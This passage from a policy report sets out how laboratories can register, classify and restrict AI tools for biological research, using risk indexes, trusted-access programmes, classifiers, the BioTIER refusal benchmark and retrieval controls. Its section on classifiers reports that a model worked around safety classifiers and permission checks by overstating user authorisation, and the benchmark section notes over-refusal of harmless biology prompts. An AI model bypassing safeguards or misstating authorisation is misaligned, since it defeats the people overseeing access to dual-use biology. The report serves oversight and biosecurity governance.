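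Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there is no established best practice for assigning levels. A full assessment would also estimate how likely a malicious person is to succeed with the tool, which requires knowledge of weapons development that most developers lack. Two competent committees could therefore place the same model at different levels. Recording a short reason beside the level would let a later reviewer see which facts the decision depended on.

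The checks on users are also based on the assumption that a tool gives access only to digital resources. Carter and Butchello say that tools connected to laboratory robots may need further oversight, and Chan and colleagues place AI systems that run experiments on their own in their high tier, because risk grows with autonomy. If the vaccine laboratory connected the protein-design model to automated equipment, it would have good reason to raise the level even if the designs were no more dangerous.

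### The Global Risk Index and "if-then" thresholds

A laboratory without the expertise to assess a tool might hope to look up its rating. The most systematic attempt at such ratings is the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools, published in September 2025 by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, and the research institute RAND Europe. Carter and Butchello adapted their misuse scenarios from the index.

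*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a set of slides from RAND Europe, describes a six-step method. The researchers first defined eight categories of tool, ranging from protein engineering and vaccine design to the automation of experiments. They then found 1,131 tools: 890 in the scientific literature, 196 through experts and 45 through a targeted search. They identified 367 with potentially frontier capabilities and selected 57 of these to represent a variety of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities. Next, they assessed the landscape, including when and where developers had released the tools. Finally, they assessed each of the 57 for misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined the results into a single score.

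RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should be assessed further case by case. The other 29, about half, needed no immediate action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says 61.5% of the "Red" tools were fully open source, which works out at eight of the 13.

The Red group makes up nearly one in four of the 57 finalists, though people sometimes quote this figure as if it covered all the tools. The proportion among all 1,131 tools could be much lower, because the researchers chose the finalists for their advanced capabilities and variety. Carter and Butchello likewise expect fewer tools at their two higher levels than at the lower ones. The index is better evidence that some highly capable tools are freely available than of how common they are.

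The ratings are also of limited use in a laboratory's register because they apply to a tool in general. A laboratory might use a Red tool safely in a restricted environment with a few trained users. It might also connect a tool rated as needing no immediate action to unpublished pathogen data, and that deployment would deserve close attention.

Ratings can also go out of date quickly. Most of the 57 finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore developing a continuously updated successor, the Risk Index Observatory. It will use automated searches to find new tools and a specialised language model to help sort them for expert review. RAND also plans a calculator that would let developers estimate the risk of their own tools, but stresses that the result would not be a safety certificate.

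A rating alone does not determine how to respond when a tool improves, so "if-then" thresholds are meant to settle this in advance by linking a particular capability to a particular response. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* reports that participants at an expert workshop favoured these thresholds because people can act on a measurable warning sign even when fully calculating the risk is impractical.

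*Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., December 2026) applies this approach to biological AI. Lee and five colleagues at RAND found that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in the technology. Their framework links hazardous capabilities and their risk thresholds to policy responses, including preparations governments can make before a capability arrives.

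The vaccine laboratory could use the same idea on a smaller scale. Its entry might state that if a new version of the protein-design model can handle viruses outside its present range, access stops until the biosafety committee has reviewed that version. Setting the rule in advance would avoid an argument on the day of the update, when scientists may be impatient to try the new version. The rule would still depend on someone testing for the capability, and a small laboratory would usually have to rely on the host's results.

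### What the law registers

Governments have mostly focused registration on developers. McKernon and colleagues propose that each country keep a registry of frontier models, and that developers have to register before releasing a model to the public. Developers would report the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, its functions, its safety test results and the monitoring planned after release, and would confirm or update this information twice a year. Registration would not be a licence, and developers would not have to meet any new safety standard to register.

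The vaccine laboratory could use such a registry to confirm that its assistant is officially registered and that the developer has tested it. The registry would contain nothing about the laboratory's database or staff. It is also unlikely to cover many specialised biological tools, because McKernon and colleagues want to set the threshold for inclusion above the general-purpose models of 2024, and Zakaria notes that developers can build many biological design tools with modest computing resources.

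The European Union's AI Act created a public database of "high-risk" AI systems, but lawmakers have delayed most of the related duties. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the amendments on 16 June, and the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported in July that they were in force. The obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that negotiators also restored a duty the reform would have removed, which requires providers to register certain systems even when they consider them exempt from the high-risk category.

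The Act gives "high-risk" a specific legal meaning. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields in the stand-alone high-risk category. Biological design is not in that category. The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The vaccine laboratory's protein-design model would therefore not normally be in the database, although a system its parent institution used to rank job applicants could well be. The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, but that duty falls on the company behind the assistant.

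New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the state has opened registration for large frontier developers, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These requirements do not cover a university or vaccine laboratory that only uses a model, or a small company that develops a protein-design tool.

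*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 14 US and four British laws, policies and guidance documents that might apply to AI for protein engineering. None had an enforceable requirement that took effect when a model produced a design, before anyone ordered or made physical material. The dashboard was a hackathon project that no legal experts validated, so it may have missed something, but its finding is consistent with the scope of the European and New York rules. For now, an institution that wants a record of its own biological deployments has to create one voluntarily or as a condition of a contract or grant.

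### Missing entries, old entries and secrecy

A register lists only what people declare, so the riskiest use may be the least likely to appear. An official-looking list could then give managers false confidence.

Comparing the register with a public list of models would not solve this. Manlangit and colleagues found that a general database of AI models included the original RFdiffusion, a protein-design tool, but omitted three related tools that appeared in a specialised database. ProteinMPNN, another influential tool, was missing from the data altogether. The biosafety officer would probably learn more by asking each research group which models it uses.

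McKernon and colleagues suggest strengthening the incentive to register with national registries by requiring users of a frontier model to verify that its developer has registered it. A laboratory can apply the same principle to resources it controls. The vaccine laboratory could refuse to connect any AI system to its sequence database unless the system had a current register entry. Scientists would then have a reason to register their systems, and the database manager would notice requests to connect unregistered ones. This would not catch a downloaded model being used on files that someone had already copied.

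Registration also has to be quick, or scientists with deadlines will avoid it. The laboratory could grant provisional entries within a day for low-risk tools that use only public data, and save the committee's time for higher levels and sensitive connections.

Outdated entries are a less dramatic problem but probably a more common one. Owners change jobs, hosts retire versions, and temporary connections become permanent. The twice-yearly update that McKernon and colleagues propose for developers would be a sensible minimum for the laboratory too, but a host may release several versions in six months, so any change to the version, the data connections or the form of access should prompt an immediate check. If permission ends automatically on the review date, a missed review blocks the account and the user complains, which is safer than an outdated approval that nobody notices.

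A complete register would also be a security risk, because it would show a thief which models are most capable, who can use them and where the sensitive data are. The Global Risk Index does not name the 57 tools it assessed. Manlangit and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate precaution, and they also avoided naming high-capability tools when describing gaps in the law. RAND plans to publish summaries from its observatory but share the detailed assessments only with trusted government audiences.

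Secrecy keeps the information from the institutions that most need it. The vaccine laboratory cannot look up whether its protein-design model was among the 13 Red tools, and must ask the host or make its own assessment. Inside the laboratory, there is less need to trade access for secrecy, because different people need different parts of a register entry. All staff could see the deployment's name, owner and permitted uses, while only the biosafety and security officers could see the data connections, the log location and the written reasons for the risk level. Those reasons need the most protection, since they may explain what a malicious user could do with the model.

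## Approved-use and prohibited-use classes

An approved-use class specifies the task a model may be used for. In the vaccine laboratory's register, the protein-design model is approved only for stabilising influenza proteins for candidate vaccines, and any other use requires a new request. A prohibited-use class covers work that stays forbidden even if the head of the laboratory asks for it. For example, the laboratory might prohibit using AI to design influenza variants that spread more easily.

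Use classes sort tasks and are separate from user tiers, which sort people or organisations by how far a host trusts them. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists*, an August 2026 announcement of 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, illustrates the difference. To qualify, the head of an academic or non-profit laboratory had to pass a verification check, and could then add the laboratory's researchers. The check established who these people were but did not widen the tasks they could do. Biologists and chemists still had to use the company's Opus models because the restrictions on its more capable Fable models applied to them.

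A topic ban is cruder than a list of approved or prohibited uses, because it treats a student who asks why governments banned biological weapons the same as a person who asks how to make one. A rule against discussing pathogens would be simple to enforce, but a vaccine laboratory could not work under it. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a set of test prompts for AI models, includes virology and even bioweapons among the subjects a model should be willing to discuss, provided the question is general or the answer is common knowledge.

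A use class determines which tasks a permission covers, whereas the risk level in a register entry determines how strict the conditions of access are.

### Open, conditional and closed

OpenAI, Anthropic and BioTIER all sort requests into roughly the same three classes. Anyone may get help with ordinary science. Verified users may also get help with dual-use work, usually for a purpose they have declared. No one may get help making a weapon.

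BioTIER defines these classes most explicitly. Its open set, Related Biology, covers harmless subjects and general questions about dangerous ones, which Marshall and colleagues think a model should never refuse. The middle set, Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern), includes detailed questions about general virus-engineering methods, which they would allow verified researchers to ask. The closed set, Catastrophe Avoidance, is much narrower and includes help with obtaining live high-risk pathogens or evading DNA order screening.

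OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar boundary for selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI. Before granting access, the company considers what an institution intends to do and its biosafety and security controls. The models give approved institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still block outputs associated with weaponisation or other acute risks.

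Anthropic makes the same distinction in cybersecurity, which has a comparable dual-use problem. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* separates "prohibited use", such as writing ransomware, from "high risk dual use", which has legitimate defensive applications. Customers cannot use the ordinary application process to unblock prohibited uses.

Even a prohibited class can have exceptions. Marshall and colleagues would let specially vetted biosecurity researchers ask a model Catastrophe Avoidance questions to find out which dangerous capabilities remain after a developer has tried to remove them. An institution that needs such testing could register a separate deployment for it, with its own users and conditions. The prohibition would then stay absolute for scientists doing ordinary research, and nobody could cite the testers' permission as a precedent.

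Marshall and colleagues also recommend leaving the closed set out of training data. This is stronger than refusal, because a model that was not trained on the material is less able to reproduce it if a safeguard fails. However, only developers can make this choice, since the material has to be excluded before training. An institution that uses someone else's model can only restrict what its staff ask and what the system returns.

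### OpenAI's Approved Use Cases

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is both the application form and the contract for a programme that gives biologists access to the company's general models. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their research purpose must be consistent with their institution's mission. The contract allows a customer to use the programme "solely for legitimate, beneficial, and institutionally authorized biology research activities" described in its approved application, and calls these activities Approved Use Cases.

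The examples range from vaccine development and genomics to laboratory support, regulatory work and supervised teaching, and they exclude very little of what a biology department does. The application sets a tighter limit, because customers may do only what they described in it. In effect, the applicant drafts its own approved-use class and OpenAI accepts or rejects it. This gives applicants a reason to be vague. If the vaccine laboratory wrote "influenza research", it would rarely have to ask for permission again, whereas "stabilising influenza proteins for candidate vaccines" would tie it to one project. OpenAI can ask for clarification before approval and at any time afterwards, so how tightly the application limits use depends largely on how often OpenAI's reviewers insist on the narrower wording.

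The contract also requires customers to have working controls of their own, including misconduct policies, channels for reporting concerns, and basic insider controls such as periodic reviews of who has access. They must also name a person responsible for monitoring insider threats and overseeing use of the programme. If a customer suspects unauthorised access, misuse or a breach of the terms, it has 24 hours to notify OpenAI. The wording leaves unclear whether the 24 hours run from the incident or from its discovery. If they run from the incident, a laboratory that checks its records once a month could miss the deadline, and on either reading OpenAI would hear about the problem late.

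Customers must also tell OpenAI about material changes to anything they stated in the application. Failing to do so, or giving false information, is a material breach. OpenAI may suspend or end access without a refund, and most customers must cover the cost of third-party claims that result from use that violates the terms. A university's lawyers are likely to take this liability seriously, so it may improve compliance more than the list of permitted activities does.

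### Rosalind Discovery and Rosalind Research

OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026. Its Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. The Research tier requires separate approval and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI describes this tier as supporting "frontier biological work".

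OpenAI's access tiers are partly user tiers and partly use classes, because OpenAI grants them to organisations but defines them by the kind of work involved. Each tier has its own biological safeguards. OpenAI monitors the Discovery tier more strictly than the Research tier, even though Discovery uses an older, less capable model. This is probably because Research customers have passed an additional review, so OpenAI can rely more on checks made before access.

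The division between the tiers would not fit the vaccine laboratory's work well. OpenAI describes planning an experiment as a Discovery task, but an experiment on a dangerous strain of influenza could be far more sensitive than much frontier research on subjects such as plant enzymes. The laboratory would therefore still need its own classes within whichever tier it had.

Both tiers cover only internal work by authorised staff. The laboratory could not let a collaborator at another university use its account, or build a service on the model for outside users, even for identical research.

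The customer's administrators do much of the enforcement. In workspaces that use custom roles, they can keep the Rosalind model off for ordinary members and turn it on for a role held by approved scientists. But if someone holds two roles, one can grant a permission that the other withholds. A scientist who changes projects and keeps an old role could therefore retain access that the laboratory believes it has removed. In enterprise workspaces, GPT-6 Rosalind Research starts with a two-week preview for administrators, during which it is off by default. The vaccine laboratory could use that time to update its register and decide which classes of use to allow for the new model.

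### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

In August 2026, Anthropic was working with the US government on a way to give life scientists access to its strongest models, and had enrolled the first participants. The Life Sciences Verification Program followed in September. Anthropic says the program gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology.

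Secondary reports describe a standard authorisation that users renew every year and a high-risk authorisation that Anthropic grants for a single project for six months. If these terms are accurate, the standard authorisation is mainly a user tier, while the high-risk one is much closer to an approved-use class because it ends unless someone justifies the project again. The six-month limit would also be a simple protection against gradual changes in a project's purpose.

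Mythos 5.2, the newest model in the programme, is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Verified biologists get Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions, and everyone else gets Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. On a test of general scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The public version therefore loses very little for scientists working outside the restricted areas. The test provides much less evidence about its performance in virology or molecular design, where the safeguards are supposed to intervene often.

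Anthropic retains data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can check for misuse. A newer arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will run automated checks on prompts and responses stored in the customer's own systems, so Anthropic need not retain them. This should suit a laboratory with unpublished results. But a project can change direction over several months, and someone who could see only the last 30 days of requests might not notice.

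### How a classifier enforces a class

A written use class has no effect on a model until something applies it to individual requests. Anthropic does this with safety classifiers. Its August revision of the Fable 5 safeguards shows how a company turns a policy into a working filter.

The process starts with what Anthropic calls the classifier's constitution, rules that separate safeguarded content from allowed content. For the revision, staff rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier and tested it. Restricted requests go to a less capable model, Opus 5.

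A classifier can block something harmless (a false positive) or miss something harmful (a false negative). Anthropic deliberately accepts some false positives. As a precaution, the classifier blocks a safety margin of requests that are very probably harmless but close to the dual-use requests Anthropic wants to block. The revision made this margin much smaller so that Fable 5 could explain a person's laboratory results or help a doctor with a clinical question.

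The number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed on fell by 85%, mainly because of the smaller margin. The classifier still restricts dual-use biology, so the drop does not mean that Anthropic now allows 85% of it. The drop also does not measure false negatives. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but this is weaker evidence than a published miss rate.

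The classifier assesses the content of a request but has no information about the person's purpose. A host can account for purpose by applying different safeguards to approved accounts, as verification programmes do when they loosen restrictions for some users. Permission should come from the account, never from a statement in the conversation. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model accepted "unverifiable claims of authorization" somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Monitoring of the company's internal use also caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. If the vaccine laboratory wants six scientists to have access to a restricted class, it should give their accounts permission and disregard any claim in a prompt about who is asking.

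### What BioTIER found

BioTIER, released in July 2026, tests how closely publicly available models keep to boundaries like these. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The prompts are divided into Catastrophe Avoidance (249), Biomedical DURC (149) and Related Biology (144). Every prompt went through three rounds of expert review, and the test includes only those on which the reviewers agreed.

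Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on 52 models from ten developers, without tools or follow-up questions. When the user is a member of the public, the correct behaviour is to refuse all 398 prompts in the two restricted sets and answer the 144 open ones. If the developer's filter had not blocked the request, a majority vote of three smaller AI models determined whether the reply contained the requested content. A reply that supplied the substance alongside a warning counted as an answer.

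| Model | Restricted prompts refused, first run | Restricted prompts refused, 2 July 2026 | Open prompts answered, first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | Not repeated | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | Not repeated | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | Not repeated | 98–100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | 98–100% |
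| GPT-oss 120B (open weights) | 47.1% | Not repeated | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | 98–100% |
| Three Mistral models | 9.1–10.2% | Not repeated | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open weights) | 5.6% | Not repeated | 98–100% |

The models that refused the largest share of dangerous requests also refused the largest share of harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly refused nearly a quarter of the open prompts. Its mistakes were concentrated in subjects close to the boundary, such as virology, and it did not refuse biology in general. Behaviour varied between models from the same developer, and Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1% of the restricted prompts. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since the test, and the scores do not apply to them.

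The scores for restricted prompts combine two sets that call for different treatment. A model that refused every Catastrophe Avoidance prompt and answered every dual-use prompt would score about 63%, because 249 of the 398 prompts are Catastrophe Avoidance prompts. That would be a poor result for a public chatbot but the right one for a system serving verified researchers. GPT-5.5's first score of 67.2% is close to this figure, but we can't tell from the total whether the model refused the right prompts.

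When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models only weeks later, three had changed substantially. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 28 percentage points more of the restricted prompts, mostly because of new blocking by software around the model. GPT-5.5 refused 15 points fewer and Grok 4.20 refused 12 points fewer. All three kept the same product name and version number. An institution that had checked GPT-5.5 in May and relied on its refusals to enforce a prohibited class would have had noticeably weaker protection by July. It would therefore need to repeat its own short set of test prompts periodically, even when the version in its register has not changed. Scores on the open prompts barely changed, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement had little effect on ordinary users.

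The test also shows that one company can achieve little by closing a class. DeepSeek-V3.1 usually answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one subject within Catastrophe Avoidance. Marshall and colleagues withhold the subject's name for safety reasons. An answer can still be wrong or useless, and BioTIER does not measure how much it would help anyone. But a prohibited class that covers only one product will not stop staff from putting the same question to another. The vaccine laboratory should therefore apply its prohibited classes to every deployment in its register, including any model it has downloaded.

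BioTIER covers the versions of models that the public can use. There is less independent evidence about the trusted-access versions offered to vetted users, and GovAI's work on trusted access under the EU AI Act found that developers evaluate these versions less consistently. This gap is serious because a mistake could matter most in the versions with the loosest safeguards. An institution that joins a trusted-access programme should ask the host which tests it ran on the version it is supplying, and should not accept results for the public version instead. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of a model available only to vetted organisations, similarly urges Anthropic to commission independent risk assessments.

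### Vaccine work that resembles pathogen work

A possible set of classes for the vaccine laboratory appears below. The tasks are invented and deliberately general.

| Task | Class | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising published influenza research or writing analysis code | Open to all staff | The institution's general approval |
| Stabilising a viral protein for a candidate vaccine | Approved for six named scientists | A declared project, renewed every year |
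| Predicting whether strains already in circulation will escape the current vaccine | Approved for named scientists, one project at a time | The biosafety officer agrees the strains and data in advance |
| Designing variants meant to spread more easily or escape immunity | Prohibited | None: no member of staff can authorise it |

The third and fourth tasks are hard to separate because both require knowing which changes let a virus avoid the immune system. Public-health agencies need this knowledge to decide which strains next year's vaccine should cover. The table separates the tasks by what they produce, so interpreting an existing strain is allowed under conditions, but proposing a new and more dangerous one is not.

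This boundary is workable but imperfect. A model that can recognise dangerous changes in an existing strain could often help someone choose such changes for a new one, and the scientist will learn something from its predictions in any case. The prohibition would also stop some vaccine researchers from using AI to anticipate a dangerous variant before it appears, and they can reasonably argue that this work would save lives. The laboratory might accept that restriction on its AI systems, or send such proposals to full dual-use review. If it chooses review, it should move the task into the conditional class, since a prohibition that a committee can lift is really a strict approval requirement.

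### A drug derived from a toxin

The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Classes based on topic or purpose would handle such a project badly. A ban on toxin research would have stopped it, while a class that allowed "therapeutic development", one of the activities in OpenAI's list, would permit it along with almost any other toxin project whose leader mentioned a disease.

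Dividing the project into tasks helps a laboratory decide which uses to approve. Working out how a venom component lowers blood pressure is clearly necessary for the drug. Producing some of the toxic component may also be necessary, because Anthropic notes that treatment research sometimes requires scientists to make the harmful compound first. Making the component easier to spread or harder to detect serves no purpose in a blood-pressure drug, so a laboratory could prohibit it outright.

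Potency is harder to write a rule for. Drug developers and poisoners both want a strong effect from a small dose, so a rule against making a toxin-derived molecule "more potent" would block ordinary medicinal chemistry. The reviewers would have to ask what the intended product is and which properties the project is trying to change. A classifier reading one request at a time will seldom have that information, but a biosafety committee can ask the scientist for it.

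### A permitted project that drifts

Suppose the vaccine laboratory's scientists begin with approved work on protein stability. After two months, one of them notices that a proposed change might also affect how the virus infects cells, and asks the model to explore it. The answer leads to another question. Each request follows sensibly from the one before, and a classifier that judges them separately may never flag one, but the scientists are now studying something the committee did not approve.

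Under OpenAI's contract, this change would probably be a breach even if the new work were good vaccine research, because the customer may do only what its application describes. The customer is also responsible under the contract for noticing the change. The scientist is best placed to notice it but has the least reason to interrupt the work, since the new question is interesting and asking permission takes time.

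The laboratory could make drift from the declared purpose easier to recognise by writing a few triggers into the class. A scientist would have to stop and ask before adding a new organism, connecting a new source of data, or studying a property, such as transmissibility, that the declared purpose does not mention. These events are easier to identify than a "significant change in direction", which people could interpret differently. Comparing the declared purpose with logged activity could catch cases where a scientist missed or ignored a trigger. An expiry date would also help, because renewal would require someone to write down what the project is now doing.

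Some changes don't need a committee. If a project moves from one seasonal influenza strain to a closely related one, for example, the biosafety officer could amend the entry the same day. Slow amendments would encourage scientists to write vague declarations at the start, which make it almost impossible to tell when a project has drifted from its declared use.

### Can anyone verify a purpose?

A host can check a scientist's name and employer but not how the scientist intends to use an answer. Critics can reasonably say that a declared purpose is therefore only an unverified claim, and that malicious applicants will give the most convincing ones. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

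The declaration is still useful because it gives OpenAI claims it can check, even though nobody can verify an applicant's sincerity. For example, OpenAI can see that a proposed virology project doesn't fit a company that makes accounting software. Once a customer has signed, OpenAI can also end its access for a false or outdated declaration without proving that anyone meant harm. Honest scientists, who are presumably the great majority, can tell more easily when they need to ask again if they have written down their purpose.

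This reasoning is weakest for the most capable adversaries. The US intelligence community judges in its 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. An institute working for such a programme could have a real public-health mission, a credible application and a named insider-threat lead, and losing its account would not deter it much. A declared purpose should therefore unlock only the conditional class, and no host should grant even that on the applicant's explanation alone. Help that would be catastrophic in the wrong hands must stay prohibited however good the explanation is.

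A state programme could still gain something from the conditional class. Preventing this completely would require refusing dual-use help to everyone, including vaccine and drug laboratories. The right balance depends on how much the model adds to what a well-resourced group can already do, and developers' own assessments of this are uncertain.

### Vague boundaries

Terms such as "legitimate", "beneficial" and "high-risk" are open to interpretation. Marshall and colleagues accept that the threshold of risk is currently a gradient and not a solid line. Only ten of their 398 restricted prompts were refused by every model in at least seven of ten attempts. Much of that variation comes from models with hardly any safeguards, but the better-protected models also refuse different kinds of question. Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical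 ones. This is a difference in policy, since a company could reasonably believe either that concepts are harmless until someone asks for a procedure or that in some fields the concept is the hard part.

BioTIER contains 542 prompts on which expert reviewers agreed, which suggests that people can apply classes consistently when they have concrete examples. However, the test excluded any prompt on which the reviewers remained divided, and real requests will include more of the cases that divide experts.

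A laboratory can reduce the vagueness by attaching examples to each class, especially pairs of similar tasks on opposite sides of the boundary. Anthropic did something comparable when it added detailed descriptions of harmless uses to its classifier's rules. BioTIER also labels each prompt with the organism, whether that organism is on an official control list, and the skill the request implies. A committee could use similar labels to write more exact rules, for instance by requiring approval for a method only when it involves a listed pathogen. That rule is clear but would miss a dangerous organism that is not on the list.

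Some requests will remain doubtful however the classes are worded. The vaccine laboratory could put these on hold and have its biosafety officer decide them within a working day. The officer would record each decision and the reason beside the class. After a year, the laboratory would have a set of rulings on its own work, which would be more useful to its scientists than a longer definition. The officer should be able to refuse a request or refer it to the committee, but not to grant an exception to a prohibited class.

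## Restrictions on what an AI system may retrieve

A use class limits the tasks scientists may give an AI system, and a retrieval restriction limits what the system may consult while doing them. The vaccine laboratory can set much of the retrieval restriction itself because it owns its sequence database.

### How a system finds and uses documents

Retrieval means looking up outside information and giving it to a model before the model answers. Suppose the laboratory connected the database to its general assistant, and a scientist asked which candidate proteins had lost their shape when warmed. Software would already have split the laboratory's notes into short passages, converted each passage into a vector, and stored the vectors in an index. A vector is a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. The software would then convert the question into a vector,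 find the passages with the nearest vectors, and copy them into the prompt beside the question for the model to answer from. One to five passages are typically enough, according to *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026).

The model's weights stay the same throughout. If the laboratory disconnects the database, the assistant can no longer search it, although saved conversations may still contain passages from earlier answers.

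A basic vector search ranks passages by their similarity to the question, regardless of who asked it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that vector databases were released without the access controls that older databases had gained over 40 years, and that early releases of several had no authentication.

AI agents often retrieve information by writing a query for a database or scientific tool, reading the result and deciding what to look up next. One question can therefore lead to several lookups that the user never asked for individually, and a restriction has to apply to each of them.

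### What a limited model can learn from its sources

A retrieval restriction prevents an AI system from supplying certain documents to its model, even though the model may be able to understand them. It works between two other controls. Developers can remove hazardous text before training so that a model does not learn it, and hosts can filter answers so that users do not see it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) shows why filtering training data cannot replace restricting retrieval. The researchers trained language models on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. They then tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions they had written from the abstracts of biology papers, with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models had little knowledge of the subject but performed well when they were given the abstract.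 The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the result shows that a model can use hazardous text it has never seen before, but not that it could solve a hard research problem with it.

A second technique, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, did stop models from using the abstracts, but it failed when O'Brien and colleagues combined retrieval with further training on hazardous text. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) similarly found that filtering was effective in specialised models but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

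O'Brien and colleagues suggest that hosts could use their finding by training a model without dual-use knowledge and connecting it to a database of that knowledge only when a trusted user is working. An institution can restrict a model's access to its own data in much the same way, even if it has no say in how the developer trained the model. The finding also means that the vaccine laboratory would learn little about what the assistant could do with the notes on influenza variants by testing the assistant alone.

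### Assistants with dozens of connections

Scientific assistants released in 2026 have made this a practical problem for ordinary laboratories. OpenAI's main access control applies to its specialist model, GPT-Rosalind, which only approved organisations can use. However, all users can combine OpenAI's life-sciences plugin with its general models. The plugin links to public databases and tools, and includes instructions for common tasks such as searching for a sequence or looking up a protein's structure.

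Claude Science, an app that Anthropic launched in June, connects its Claude models to more than 60 scientific databases. A coordinating agent can start other agents, which search several sources and combine the results. Laboratories can add their own datasets and tools, so one conversation may contain both public and unpublished data. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), the app runs on the laboratory's own computers and sends Claude only the context needed for each step, which avoids uploading a whole dataset. This offers less protection when the sensitive part is a single line, because the step may need that line as context.

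On team and enterprise plans, an administrator must enable Claude Science. The built-in connections to public databases are then on by default, except in organisations that have enabled HIPAA compliance. According to Anthropic's *Connectors and skills*, an organisation can turn off individual connections for everyone. An institution that approved Claude before June and later enabled Claude Science would have dozens of data connections that its original review did not cover.

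### Choosing what the assistant can reach

The simplest restriction is to index the database's published sequences, unpublished sequences and variant notes separately, and connect the assistant, which all staff may use, only to the index of published sequences.

Han and colleagues compare separate indexes with a single shared index, where software searches everything and discards the results a user may not see. The shared index stores each item once, but it spends time searching forbidden material and can miss permitted records unless it searches more widely. An index for each role avoids both problems but duplicates every item that several roles share. In a small example with three roles, separate indexes needed 1.5 times the storage. Han and colleagues propose a mixture that copies some groups of data and merges others within a storage limit. The laboratory has few roles and one especially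 sensitive collection, so duplication should be manageable. Physical separation also prevents a mistake in the filter for one index from exposing the contents of another.

The index needs the same protection as the original documents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research showing that someone who obtains a text vector can reconstruct most of the text behind it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of retrieval protection, describes a case in which vectors marked as deleted stayed in the index and remained recoverable until someone rebuilt it. If the laboratory withdraws a set of variant notes, it should therefore also rebuild the index.

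Within each index, the assistant should search with the permissions of the person asking. If it used a single account that can read everything, which is easier to set up, any user could ask a question and obtain a document they are not allowed to open. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing company AI systems, would also check the purpose of each request. A scientist might be allowed to read the variant notes for work on the protein-stability project but not for work on a new project. The system would record the query, the user, the sources and their versions, and why it allowed or refused access. These permissions depend on correct labels. If someone copies variant notes into the minutes of a staff meeting, the assistant may treat the minutes as an ordinary document.

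A list of allowed sources and tools controls access to information outside the database. Claude Science has such a list for websites, which an organisation can manage. Turning off a connector may not be enough to block a source, because code that Claude runs can reach many public databases directly. The app shows the user a permission card the first time it needs access to a new site. The vaccine laboratory should probably manage the list centrally, because a scientist in the middle of an analysis has an incentive to click "allow".

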